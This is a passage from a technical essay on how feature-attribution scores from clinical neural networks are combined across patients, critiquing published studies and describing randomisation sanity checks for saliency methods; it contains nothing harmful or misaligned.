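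Engineers also have to choose whether to keep the signs of attributions when combining them. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) sums a feature's attributions over time, using either signed or absolute values depending on the problem. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both the absolute value of the signed mean and the mean of the absolute values. It describes the first as playing down features whose attributions change sign between samples, and the second as finding the most active features.

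### One patient can decide the mean

Suppose a cohort has five patients and three features, with these gradient magnitudes:

| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

The rules give four different orders.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.28 | C, A, B |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Top-1 count | 4 | 0 | 1 | A, C, B |
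| Top-2 count | 4 | 5 | 1 | B, A, C |

C has the highest mean only because of patient 5. Its average among the other four patients is 0.1, the lowest of the three features. B ranks last in the top-1 count, with zero, although it is just behind A in four patients and ahead of A in the fifth. B ranks first in the top-2 count because it is the only feature that is always in the top two.

In a larger cohort, C would rank first by the mean if more than about 6.5% of patients resembled patient 5, but it would rank first by the median or the top-1 count only if more than half did. The median and top-1 count are therefore more robust to a small group of such patients. That helps if the group's gradients are large for a less interesting reason, but it hides a real effect if these patients have a rare condition in which C does decide the risk.

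One such reason is a threshold. The lactate switch described earlier has a slope of 3.75 at a lactate of 4 mmol/L and 0.00009 at a lactate of 8. A patient at the threshold therefore adds about 40,000 times as much to lactate's mean gradient as a patient at 8. A mean gradient can depend mostly on how many patients are near a steep part of the function.

The mean also depends on whether the analyst differentiates the score or the probability, but the counts do not. Suppose the magnitudes above are gradients of the score, patients 1 to 4 have a predicted risk of 50%, and patient 5 has a risk of 99%. Differentiating the probability instead multiplies each patient's gradients by *p*(1 − *p*). The means become 0.100 for A, 0.091 for B and 0.032 for C, so C falls from first to last.

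Dividing each patient's magnitudes by their total before averaging gives every patient equal weight, but still gives more credit to a feature that leads by a wide margin than to one that barely leads. In the example, the average shares are 39% for A, 35% for B and 26% for C.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that many global importance scores are averages of local ones. An average over a sample of patients has a sampling error, and so does the difference between two features' averages. In the example, C leads A by 0.84 on average, but the standard error of that difference is 1.24. A leads B by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. Five patients are too few to settle either comparison, and a list that gives only the order doesn't show this. *φ-Table* (2025) similarly criticises the usual global format for SHAP, which ranks features by magnitude without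 summarising direction, uncertainty or stability.

### When signs cancel

A network that has learned the U-shaped relationship between potassium and risk might have a potassium gradient of −0.4 in patients with low potassium and +0.4 in patients with high potassium. If the cohort contains equal numbers of both, the signed mean is zero. A minor feature with a gradient of +0.1 in every patient then ranks above potassium, although the model is four times as sensitive to potassium in each patient. The mean absolute gradient ranks the two features correctly, but it doesn't show that the potassium gradient changes sign. Averaging the signed gradients separately for patients with low and high potassium would show this.

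Gradients of opposite sign can also cancel within a single patient. Suppose a network responds to a rising heart rate by adding 0.5 × (heart rate at hour 48 − heart rate at hour 47) to the score. The gradients for the two readings are +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero. This sum correctly shows that raising both readings equally doesn't change the score, but a ranking based on it would wrongly treat heart rate as a feature the network doesn't use.

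IG avoids this problem if the baseline is a constant heart rate. The two attributions then add up to 0.5 times the patient's rise, so the sum is zero only when there was no rise. Summing over time before taking the absolute value therefore works better for IG than for plain gradients. Summing first also suits laboratory results carried forward over several hours.

### Counting the largest gradients in bladder cancer

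The bladder cancer study mentioned earlier, which ranked features by the local derivative of the hidden state instead of the full gradient, combined results across patients by counting. Zhang and Shi (2024), in *LSTM-COX Model*, used public data on 118 patients whose tumours could recur several times. They arranged the records in three-step sequences and trained a 20-unit LSTM. The LSTM's output went into a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. The combined model had a concordance index of 0.90 on test patients, meaning it ordered 90% of comparable pairs correctly.

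Zhang and Shi counted features in two ways. First, they counted how often each feature appeared in the test samples' explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. A feature named "stop" appeared 51 times, tumour size at recurrence 23 times, the number of recurrences 22 times and the number of tumours at recurrence 13 times. Second, they computed $\partial h_t/\partial x_t$ on the training data and counted how often each feature had the largest gradient. Tumour size at recurrence and the number of recurrences had the highest counts.

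The two methods could disagree over "stop" without either having failed, because LIME examined the model's output for test patients, while the derivative described the hidden state for training patients. The paper doesn't specify how the derivatives of the 20 hidden units were combined into one number per feature. TensorFlow, which Zhang and Shi used for this step, adds them by default, so derivatives with opposite signs would cancel.

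A larger problem is what "stop" means. Zhang and Shi describe it as the time when treatment stopped, and conclude that the duration of treatment is critical for predicting recurrence. Debian's *Bladder Cancer Recurrences*, the documentation for the same dataset in the statistical language R, defines "start" and "stop" as the beginning and end of each observation interval. An invented patient shows how the data work, with times in months:

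| Step | Start | Stop | Number of recurrences | Tumour size at recurrence (cm) | Interval ended with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Recurrence |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Recurrence |
| 3 | 12 | 30 | 2 | 0 | End of follow-up |

Zhang and Shi calculated each patient's survival time as the last "stop" minus the first "start". For this patient it is 30 − 0 = 30, which is also the value of "stop" at step 3. The network therefore receives the survival time, rescaled, as an input whenever the sequence includes the patient's last record. This problem, known as target leakage, would explain why "stop" came first in the LIME counts by such a margin, and it has nothing to do with the duration of treatment.

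The two features with the highest gradient counts, tumour size at recurrence and number of recurrences, also leak information. Zhang and Shi entered a size of 0 where there was no recurrence, so a positive value reveals that the interval ended in one. The number of recurrences covers a patient's whole follow-up, so the network can already tell at step 1 how often the cancer will return. The paper's statistics confirm this, because the number of recurrences averages 3.6 per record and the event number only 2.7, whereas a running count of recurrences could never exceed the event number.

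The rankings may still reflect what the network learned, because a network given the answer in its inputs is likely to use it. But they cannot identify risk factors that a doctor could act on, and no rule for combining patients would have revealed the leak. The leak may also account for some of the LSTM's lead over the older, conventional survival models, which reached concordance indices of 0.71 to 0.78 using variables such as treatment, number of tumours and tumour size.

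Zhang and Shi also list treatment among the features that the gradients emphasise. They coded placebo as 1, thiotepa as 2 and vitamin B6 as 3. A derivative with respect to that code describes a small step along a line from placebo through thiotepa to vitamin B6, but such a step corresponds to no clinical change.

### Averages over hours and patients

Hospital studies with larger cohorts more often use averages. In *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients at a Taiwanese hospital would return to the emergency department within three days and need intensive care or emergency surgery, or suffer a cardiac arrest. Their model processes 24 hourly steps of vital signs with a temporal convolutional network, which applies filters across the hours and is not recurrent, and handles fixed features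 such as age with a transformer. They took the absolute gradient at every step and averaged it over the 24 steps, then over patients. Heart rate ranked first and systolic blood pressure second.

The median patient had only two hours of vital signs, and the researchers padded shorter records to 24. If padded hours have zero gradients, a patient with two real hours, each with a gradient of 0.6, averages 0.05, while a patient with the same gradient in 24 real hours averages 0.6. The second patient counts 12 times as much in the cohort ranking only because they stayed longer. If padded hours have nonzero gradients, most of the typical patient's score comes from padding. Averaging over only the measured hours would avoid both problems.

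The units are another weakness. Hsu and colleagues describe standardising the fixed features but not the vital signs. If the vital signs were left in their original units, the ranking compares the effect of a change of one beat per minute in heart rate with that of a change of one degree in body temperature.

Hsu and colleagues also draw conclusions that the mean absolute gradient can't support. Their example patient had a predicted risk of 63% and a heart rate of 90 to 100 throughout the stay, and heart rate ranked first among the patient's features. They take this to suggest that persistently fast heart rates make a high-risk return more likely. An absolute gradient has no sign, so heart rate could just as well rank first in a model where a faster heart rate lowers the risk. The cohort ranking was also a poor guide to this patient's other features. Diastolic pressure and oxygen saturation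 came second and third for the patient, ahead of systolic pressure, which ranked second for the cohort. Only about 1% of the patients in the high-risk task had a high-risk return, so the cohort average comes almost entirely from patients who did not.

For the fixed features, Hsu and colleagues used the transformer's attention weights, the shares it assigns to different inputs when combining them. They conclude from the importance analysis that the vital-sign network contributes more than the transformer. But gradients and attention weights have no common unit, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared. The study also tested the contributions more directly by removing each part. The precision–recall score fell from 0.094 to 0.039 without the transformer and to 0.074 without the vital-sign network, which suggests that the transformer contributes more.

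In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026) chose the rule $R_i$ above, which is better suited to their method. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on the first 12 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would later need kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. Patients needed it in about 3% of nearly 63,000 stays. The researchers computed IG, summed each feature's signed attributions over the 12 hours, took the absolute value for each patient and averaged over patients. The rule works well for their fixed variables, such as age, which they repeated at every hour, because the sum combines all 12 copies into one score.

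The influential laboratory features included anion gap, creatinine, ionised calcium, haemoglobin, chloride, bicarbonate and base excess. Several of these reflect acid–base balance. Laboratories usually calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and base excess depends on bicarbonate and acidity. Suppose IG assigns one patient's anion gap +0.3, chloride −0.2 and bicarbonate +0.1. Together they raise the score by 0.2, but their absolute values add up to 0.6. The feature-by-feature ranking therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on acid–base balance as a whole. To measure this, one would add the group's signed attributions within each patient before taking the absolute value.

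The names of these features can also mislead, because many of the laboratory values are estimates. Doctors had measured lactate in only 3.6% of the hours in intensive care. Mamandipoor and colleagues filled the gaps with hourly estimates from separate models, which used vital signs, medications, ventilator settings and other data. Using these estimates instead of carrying old values forward raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.923 to 0.951. But an attribution for creatinine at an hour without a blood test is an attribution for an estimate, and part of the credit may belong to the data used to produce that estimate. Tracing the credit back to those data would require applying gradients, or another attribution method, to the estimating models too.

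### Signed scores for blood pressure

*Learning to Identify Patients at Risk of Uncontrolled Hypertension* (Mohammadi, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an LSTM that used up to six visits to predict whether a patient's blood pressure would be uncontrolled within three months. The researchers applied IG and ranked the features by the absolute size of their signed scores. The time between visits came first at −0.068, followed by the latest systolic pressure at +0.024. The minus sign means that the time between visits lowered the predicted risk on balance, relative to the baseline. The paper does not state how the researchers combined scores across patients. If they averaged the signed scores, features that raise predicted risk in some patients and lower it in others would rank too low.

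Time between visits ranks first, which is surprising because the task is about blood pressure. Part of the reason is that blood pressure is split across many rows of the table, with separate entries for systolic readings and for controlled or uncontrolled status at earlier visits. Thirteen of the top 20 rows are blood pressure entries, and together they rank first by a wide margin, with scores that add up to 0.205, three times the score for time between visits.

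Mohammadi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which was about as accurate as the LSTM (AUROC of 0.719 against 0.714). Its largest weights were for the three latest systolic readings, and the time between visits was not in its top 50. A feature can rank differently in this list and the LSTM's even if both models use it in the same way, because a regression weight is a slope, while an IG score also depends on the input's distance from the baseline. The difference in rankings is therefore limited evidence that the models disagree. Applying IG to the regression with the same baseline would have made the lists comparable. Permuting the visit gaps between patients would test whether the LSTM's accuracy depends on them.

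### A median and a warning

Nigo, Rasmy and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture*, used a GRU to predict from a patient's past diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests whether a culture would grow MRSA within two weeks. MRSA is a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. The model reached an AUROC of 0.911 on patients from Houston. The researchers used IG to score the contribution of each event on each day, then took the median score for each frequent feature.

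The model's input contains only events that occurred, so the median for a diagnosis presumably covers only the patients who had it. Such a ranking favours codes that matter a lot when present, even if few patients have them. For example, a code that contributes 0.5 in 2% of patients would rank above one that contributes 0.2 in 40%, although the second contributes eight times as much when averaged over the whole cohort (0.08 versus 0.01). Limiting the list to frequent features reduces this imbalance but does not remove it.

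Skin abscesses and boils, which MRSA often causes, had some of the highest median scores among admission diagnoses. Nigo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily interpret the scores for earlier antibiotics clinically. They suggest that an influential event may be a proxy for something else in the patient's history. To evaluate the explanations, they reviewed the scores for every event in the records of 10 patients, using a dashboard that clinicians can browse. This review shows how the scores behave in individual records, but it covers too few patients to validate a cohort ranking.

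Nigo and colleagues recommend the scores mainly for explaining individual predictions and warn against using them to infer risk factors for a population, because the scores differ from logistic regression coefficients and from feature importance measures such as SHAP. The contrast with SHAP is less clear than they suggest, since the usual global SHAP ranking is also an average of scores for individual cases. Their warning also applies to SHAP rankings because neither method distinguishes causes from markers.

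### What counting gains and loses

*Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a study of heart failure, applies the same counting rule to attention weights instead of gradients. Its model is a feed-forward network with no time steps. For each patient, an extra layer assigns attention weights to 105 features, and the weights sum to 1. The researchers counted how often each feature was among a patient's top 10. The study also reports some of the individual weights, which show what a count leaves out.

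NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, was in the top 10 for all 736 patients. Calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, came second with 374 patients, and left atrial diameter third with 225. Together, the 10 features in the full table filled 2,375 of the 7,360 top-10 places (736 patients with 10 places each). The other 95 features filled the remaining two-thirds, so the cohort list omits most of what ranked highly for individual patients.

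The weights for two patients show how much the count flattens:

| Patient 1 | Weight | Patient 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP | 0.114 | NT-proBNP | 0.192 |
| Sodium | 0.035 | Systolic pressure | 0.040 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.028 | Left ventricular volume | 0.033 |
| Spironolactone (a diuretic) | 0.027 | Diabetes | 0.028 |
| Left ventricular volume index | 0.025 | Platelet count | 0.028 |
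| Calcium channel blocker | 0.024 | | |
| Left atrial diameter | 0.023 | | |

In patient 2, NT-proBNP has almost five times the weight of systolic pressure, yet the count for each feature goes up by one. In patient 1, only 0.005 separates third place from seventh. A slightly different training run could reorder these features, and any that fell below tenth place would not be counted for that patient. Chen, Dong and colleagues also point out that attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

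Near-ties distort the counts most when *k* = 1. If creatinine has a magnitude of 0.41 and urea 0.39 in each of 1,000 patients, creatinine ranks first in all of them. If retraining lowered creatinine by 0.02 and raised urea by 0.02, urea would rank first in all of them, although the averages would hardly change. Correlated features can also rank below an unrelated one. If creatinine and urea each have a magnitude of 0.4 and heart rate has 0.5, heart rate ranks first in every patient, even if the model relies more on kidney function as a whole. Replacing creatinine and urea with a single kidney score could move kidney function to first place.

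Counting prevents one extreme gradient from dominating the ranking, since each patient adds at most one to a feature's count. A count is also easier to explain, because "first in 400 of 500 patients" means more to most readers than an average gradient of 0.03. However, top-1 counts always add up to the number of patients (if there are no ties), so even an untrained network will have a feature that comes first. The count also depends on *k*, as the five patients showed. With 105 features and *k* = 10, a feature ranked at random would reach the top 10 in about 70 of 736 patients, which gives a baseline for judging the counts.

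Neither a count nor an average can represent two groups of patients with different risk factors. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes treating each patient's attributions as a weighted ranking, grouping patients with similar rankings, and giving each group its own explanation. For the five patients, this would give A, B, C for the first four and C, B, A for the fifth, but one patient is too few to tell a subgroup from an outlier. If 100 patients in a cohort of 1,000 had the second pattern, the grouping would reveal them, whereas the top-1 count would show A far ahead and the mean would put C first for everyone.

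## Agreement with clinicians and known risk factors

Clinical papers most often defend a feature ranking by noting that it matches medical knowledge. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* calls such a match "reassuring", and *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, which classifies heart rhythms, calls it a "powerful 'sanity check'". Both used SHAP, but studies of recurrent networks argue the same way. In *Visual Summary of Value-level Feature Attribution in Prediction Classes* (2020), an RNN trained on intensive care records linked fluids and other "inputs" to survival more strongly than laboratory tests or procedures. A specialist found this reasonable because fluids affect the heart, kidneys, gut and immune system.

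### The argument and its weakest premise

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The ranking matches known risk factors.
2. A faithful method would usually produce such a match.
3. An unfaithful method would rarely produce one.

If all three premises are true, the method is probably faithful. The second assumes that the model relies on known risk factors, which is not always true.

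The third premise matters most, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose 70% of trained models rely on sound medicine, and a faithful method gives a plausible ranking for 90% of these models and 20% of the others, or 69% overall. A reader who is initially 50% confident that a method is faithful sees it give a plausible ranking. If unfaithful methods give plausible rankings only 5% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to 93%. If they do so 60% of the time, it should rise only to 53%.

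There are good reasons to expect the higher figure. Researchers choose inputs that doctors consider relevant, so even a random selection from them can look sensible. Some methods, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG), also tend to give higher scores to inputs that are far from their reference values. Suppose a network has learned nothing and has slopes of similar size for every input, and a patient's lactate is 4 standard deviations above average while all other readings are within 0.5. Lactate would score at least eight times as high as any other input, and a doctor would find that ranking sensible.

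Medical explanations are also flexible. If the RNN had linked fluids to death instead of survival, a specialist could have explained that just as easily by noting that doctors give more fluids to patients in shock.

### Agreement without the network

In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) measured how often experts agreed with several explanation methods. They trained a 64-unit LSTM on MIMIC-III records to predict death in hospital, and studied alerts for patients whose risk had risen by at least half since hour 12 of their stay, to 20% or more. Each method selected the three laboratory results or vital signs that best explained the rise. One intensive care doctor and two medical students jointly rated the selections for 40 alerts, in random order. They used a five-point scale to rate how likely each result was to indicate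 that the patient had got worse since the last ward round, and the top two ratings counted as correct.

The team ran a second task with a known answer. The network had to detect kidney injury that had already occurred, which the team defined by creatinine and urine output. A method was correct if its top result was a recent value of either. The table shows precision, the share of selections that were correct, with 95% intervals where the study gives them.

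| Method | Deterioration, judged by experts (top 3) | Kidney injury, known answer (top 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Input gradient | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal IG | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

On the expert-judged task, the input gradient did little better than random choice, and their intervals overlap. Temporal IG, which uses the patient's earlier results as its baseline, did best, with a precision of 0.57. But the odds ratio, which compares how common a value is among patients who died and among those who survived, reached 0.52 without using the network at all. Temporal IG's score is therefore weak evidence that it reflects what the LSTM computes.

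The kidney task has a better reference answer, because it comes from the definition of the label rather than from opinion. But the task has the same weakness, since the odds ratio again scores almost as well as the best gradient method. The task does show that plain gradients can find the relevant inputs. Their low score against the experts' ratings could therefore mean either that the mortality network relied on results that experts don't regard as signs of deterioration or that the gradients were misleading, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

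Part of temporal IG's success may come from its baseline. The raters were looking for changes since the ward round, and temporal IG gives a score of exactly zero to any result that has not changed, however the network uses it. For one patient with suspected sepsis, it selected a diastolic blood pressure of 55 (previously 72), a mean pressure of 74 (previously 95) and low urine output, and the raters accepted all three. The odds ratio selected an oxygen level of 100%, which they rejected. Hardt and colleagues suspect that such readings are more common in patients on ventilators and so indicate risk indirectly. If the LSTM had learned this pattern, a faithful explanation would have included the oxygen level, and its precision would have been lower because the raters rejected that reading.

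The researchers also limited the inputs to about 40 tests that clinicians find easy to interpret. For example, they left out red cell distribution width, which predictive models often use, because doctors don't understand well why it matters. This is sensible for an alert that a busy doctor has to read, but it also guarantees some agreement with clinicians. A separate model generated the alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to them.

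In a study of critically ill children, the agreement may likewise come from the records. Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, trained a three-layer LSTM on data from 9,855 intensive care stays, with 398 inputs per hour. Each input after the first hour was the change since the previous hour. They used two methods instead of ranking features by their gradients. Learned binary masks search for a small set of changes that must be set to zero to bring the predicted risk down to zero, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. To find the features that mattered most in sepsis, they compared average attributions for patients with and without it, and they did the same for brain tumours.

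Clinical expectations matched 13 of the 15 leading features for sepsis and 5 of 11 for brain tumours. Five of the sepsis features were antibiotics, which doctors give to sepsis patients far more often than to others. A mask can select only inputs that changed, so it cannot select vancomycin for a child who never receives it. A method that selected changes at random would therefore also rank antibiotics high for sepsis. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the match may reflect this bias in the records. They suggest comparing the attributions with how often each drug was given, but left this for future work.

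They also interpret the less specific features generously. They find it reassuring that general signs of critical illness ranked high, since the network predicts death. They also find it remarkable that signs of particular diseases ranked high, since the network's inputs didn't include diagnoses. If both kinds of feature count in a method's favour, hardly any list could count against it. The result of 5 out of 11 for brain tumours would be poor if the team had set a threshold beforehand.

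### What clinicians' ratings measure

Even careful clinician ratings may reflect the model rather than the attribution method. Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, compared an LSTM with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They measured each variable's importance by how much accuracy the model lost when they shuffled its values. Two intensive care physicians rated the variables' clinical relevance, and the researchers averaged the ratings over each model's top *k* variables. The LSTM's variables had the higher average when *k* was small, but at 15 variables the trees' average was higher, at just below 2.

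The LSTM produced the more plausible short list of features, but the best tree model was more accurate, with a precision–recall score of 0.657 against 0.626. The trees relied most on the time since admission, which is not a risk factor in the usual sense but was clearly useful. Training separate tree models for each of the first 48 hours, with another for later times, raised the score from 0.641 to 0.657. The LSTM relied most on dialysis, which is plausible because dialysis treats kidney failure. Starting dialysis was also one of the study's criteria for kidney injury, so its high rank may reflect the definition of the outcome as much as anything the network learned about kidneys.

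Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the plausibility and faithfulness of several attribution methods in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They used five networks trained on intensive care records, none of them an LSTM or GRU. They measured plausibility by how well the attributions picked out observations that count as severe under SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, and faithfulness by how much the prediction changed when they replaced the top-ranked observations. IG was more faithful than WinIT, a method based on removing features over windows of time, on all five networks, but WinIT was more plausible on four. Choosing between the two by their agreement with SOFA would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful method on those four networks. On STraTS, one of the four, WinIT had a plausibility AUROC of 0.621 against 0.577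 for IG, but a faithfulness score of 0.032 against 0.067.

Yeo and colleagues also asked four clinicians to judge 50 pairs of explanations written by a language model. In each pair, one explanation used the inputs that IG ranked highest, and the other used labelled clinical patterns that the team's own method had found in the network's internal states. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the explanations based on patterns for clinical reasoning and usefulness, but were almost evenly split on faithfulness. Much of the advantage came from the labels, and without them the team's method no longer clearly won. The researchers warn that a language model can write a fluent explanation from any source, so a good explanation may not reflect how the network works.

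Hiding the source of an explanation from raters removes one bias, but their ratings still can't separate what the model learned from how well the method explains it. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, used gradients to extract the most influential phrases from a convolutional network that identified medical conditions in discharge summaries. Clinicians who didn't know where the phrases came from rated their relevance at 2.44 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.9 for concepts from a random forest. Both the models and the extraction methods differed, so the gap may only mean that the convolutional network had learned better indicators. The network's phrases for advanced heart disease included "bifurcation aneurysm clipping", an operation on a blood vessel that is usually in the brain. A low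 rating for that phrase wouldn't show whether the network had learned something odd or the gradient had picked out the wrong words.

Many clinician panels rate the usability of explanations rather than their correctness. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, 206 clinicians rated how easy three SHAP displays were to understand and use. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) reports a similar assessment with 30 clinicians. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60, which the paper treats only as a source of hypotheses. Clinicians have to understand an explanation for it to be useful on a ward, but an incorrect explanation can be as easy to understand as a correct one.

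### Implausible rankings that expose a fault

A faithful method applied to a flawed model should produce a ranking that looks wrong. For example, in Lyu and colleagues' tree model, SHAP linked fluids and furosemide, a drug that increases urine output, to a higher risk of kidney injury. But when the researchers compared treated and untreated patients at similar risk, both treatments were followed by slightly fewer kidney injuries. Doctors give these treatments to patients whose kidneys are already in danger, and the model had apparently learned that association. If so, SHAP accurately described the model's misleading link between treatment and risk. Patients who received either treatment also had slightly more false alarms (53.3% against 51.2%).

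The best argument for comparing rankings with medical knowledge comes from cases where a model learns a misleading association. In the most famous one, recounted by Gehrmann and colleagues, a model of pneumonia mortality associated asthma with better survival. The hospital admitted every pneumonia patient with a history of asthma to intensive care, however mild the illness, so in the data asthma went with less severe disease. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed intensive care could have sent home patients who would survive only with that care. *ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres, 2019) cites the case as a reason to build explanations into clinical models.

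This defence is a reason to check the model, but it doesn't show that a plausible ranking is faithful. When a ranking lists asthma as lowering risk, either the model has learned something harmful or the method has misrepresented the model. An analyst can find out which by running the model with and without the asthma code. When the ranking looks right, nobody has a reason to run that check. A feature that leaks the outcome can also look right, as "stop" did in the bladder cancer study.

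Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a feature ranking that looked sensible. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, they trained a non-recurrent network to predict death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care. They summarised each of 317 vital signs, laboratory tests and other charted items by its mean, minimum, maximum, last value and count (the number of times staff recorded it). They ranked the inputs with expected gradients, a form of IG that averages over many baselines, here drawn from 500 training patients.

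The leading features were age, motor response on a coma scale, eye opening, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The paper calls them "clinically coherent", and intensive care doctors would agree. But several counts of how often something was measured also ranked high, including the number of temperature readings, which was in the top 12. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the 317 counts alone, without the measured values. It predicted death with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.731 for SOFA and 0.793 for SAPS-II, two standard severity scores. Staff measure unstable patients more often, so the counts reflect how worried staff were about each patient.

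Removing the counts from the full set of inputs lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, so the measured values carry most of the same information. Ismukhamedova and colleagues treat the counts as a concern for using the model at other hospitals, because a ward that takes everyone's temperature every hour would have high counts for healthy and dying patients alike.

Recurrent models can learn the same shortcut from the masks, because the sum of a variable's 48 hourly mask values is the number of hours in which staff measured it. If the analyst adds the scores for a variable's value and its mask, a network that relies on how often nurses take a temperature will appear to rely on fever. Ranking masks and values separately would show the difference.

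## The randomised-weights and randomised-labels tests

A feature ranking can satisfy clinicians even if it depends little on the network. A more direct check is to change the network, compute the attributions again and see whether they change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this kind and tried them on image classifiers. Some popular methods gave almost the same picture for a trained network as for one with random weights.

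### The logic of the tests

In the weight randomisation test, an analyst computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces all the weights with random numbers and computes the map again. Replacing the weights erases everything the network learned, so if the map hardly changes, it can't have reflected much of that learning.

In the label randomisation test, the analyst shuffles the labels among the training examples and trains a second network of the same design on them, using the same procedure. This network still learns something, but not how inputs relate to their true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same for both networks, they do not explain the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

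A method can respond to randomised weights but not to randomised labels, or the reverse. For example, if a method simply displays the filters in a network's first layer, randomising the weights would change the display completely. But if a network trained on shuffled labels still learned to detect edges, its filters might look much like those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues describe the general principle in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave a method's output the same. Every method has some, and a user should reject a method whose invariances conflict with the task. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its LSTM has learned a quirk of local record-keeping can't use a method that would give the same ranking for an LSTM that had learned nothing.

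### Networks and procedures

The study used three kinds of network, none of them recurrent. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across an image, so each unit in its first layer responds to a small patch. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer.

| Network | Images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, a deep CNN | ImageNet (photographs of objects and animals) | 93.9% (true label among the top five guesses) |
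| CNN with two convolutional layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.2% on MNIST |
| MLP with two hidden layers | MNIST and Fashion MNIST | 98.7% on MNIST |

The researchers randomised the weights in several ways. Besides replacing all of them at once, they used cascading randomisation, which starts at the output layer and works down:

1. Compute the saliency map of the trained network.
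2. Replace the output layer's weights with random values and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and compute the map again.
4. Continue until every layer is random.

For Inception v3 this took 17 stages, each randomising another block of layers. The output layer turns the features found by the rest of the network into a prediction, so randomising it ruins the prediction but leaves the learned features intact. A map that stays the same after this does not depend on how the network uses those features.

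The researchers also randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

An analyst could run the same cascade on an LSTM, starting with the final layer and ending with the weights applied to the input record. But the LSTM uses the same recurrent weights at every hour, so randomising them would change all 48 steps at once.

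For the label test, the researchers trained the CNN and the MLP on shuffled labels until each matched those labels on more than 95% of the training examples, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, each network's accuracy was no better than chance, about 10% with ten classes. The researchers then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

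The 95% threshold confirms that the second network has fitted its labels, but it would be a weaker check for a mortality model. About 13% of patients died in the intensive care benchmark described earlier, so a network could reach 87% accuracy on shuffled labels by predicting survival for everyone. An analyst would need a measure such as AUROC on the training data to confirm that the network had memorised which patients were labelled "died".

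### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of the measures are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version ranks absolute values, so it measures whether the same pixels have large scores, regardless of sign. The other keeps the signs, so a pixel whose score changes from strongly positive to strongly negative moves from one end of the ranking to the other.

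The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps. The fourth measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map. The researchers used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because these measures suit natural photographs.

To establish a baseline for "no similarity", the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs were compared with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. A clearly positive value therefore means that two maps share some structure. But both maps in a randomisation test come from the same photograph, so the shared structure may come from the photograph rather than the network.

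Only the Spearman measures carry over easily to patient records, because a table with lactate in one column and sodium in the next has no meaningful edges between columns. The Spearman measure with absolute values suits a ranking by mean absolute gradient, but a ranking by signed mean also requires the version without them.

Later studies have changed the set of measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses HOG and the Spearman correlation of absolute values, but leaves out SSIM because it can stay misleadingly high after randomisation.

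### Results by method

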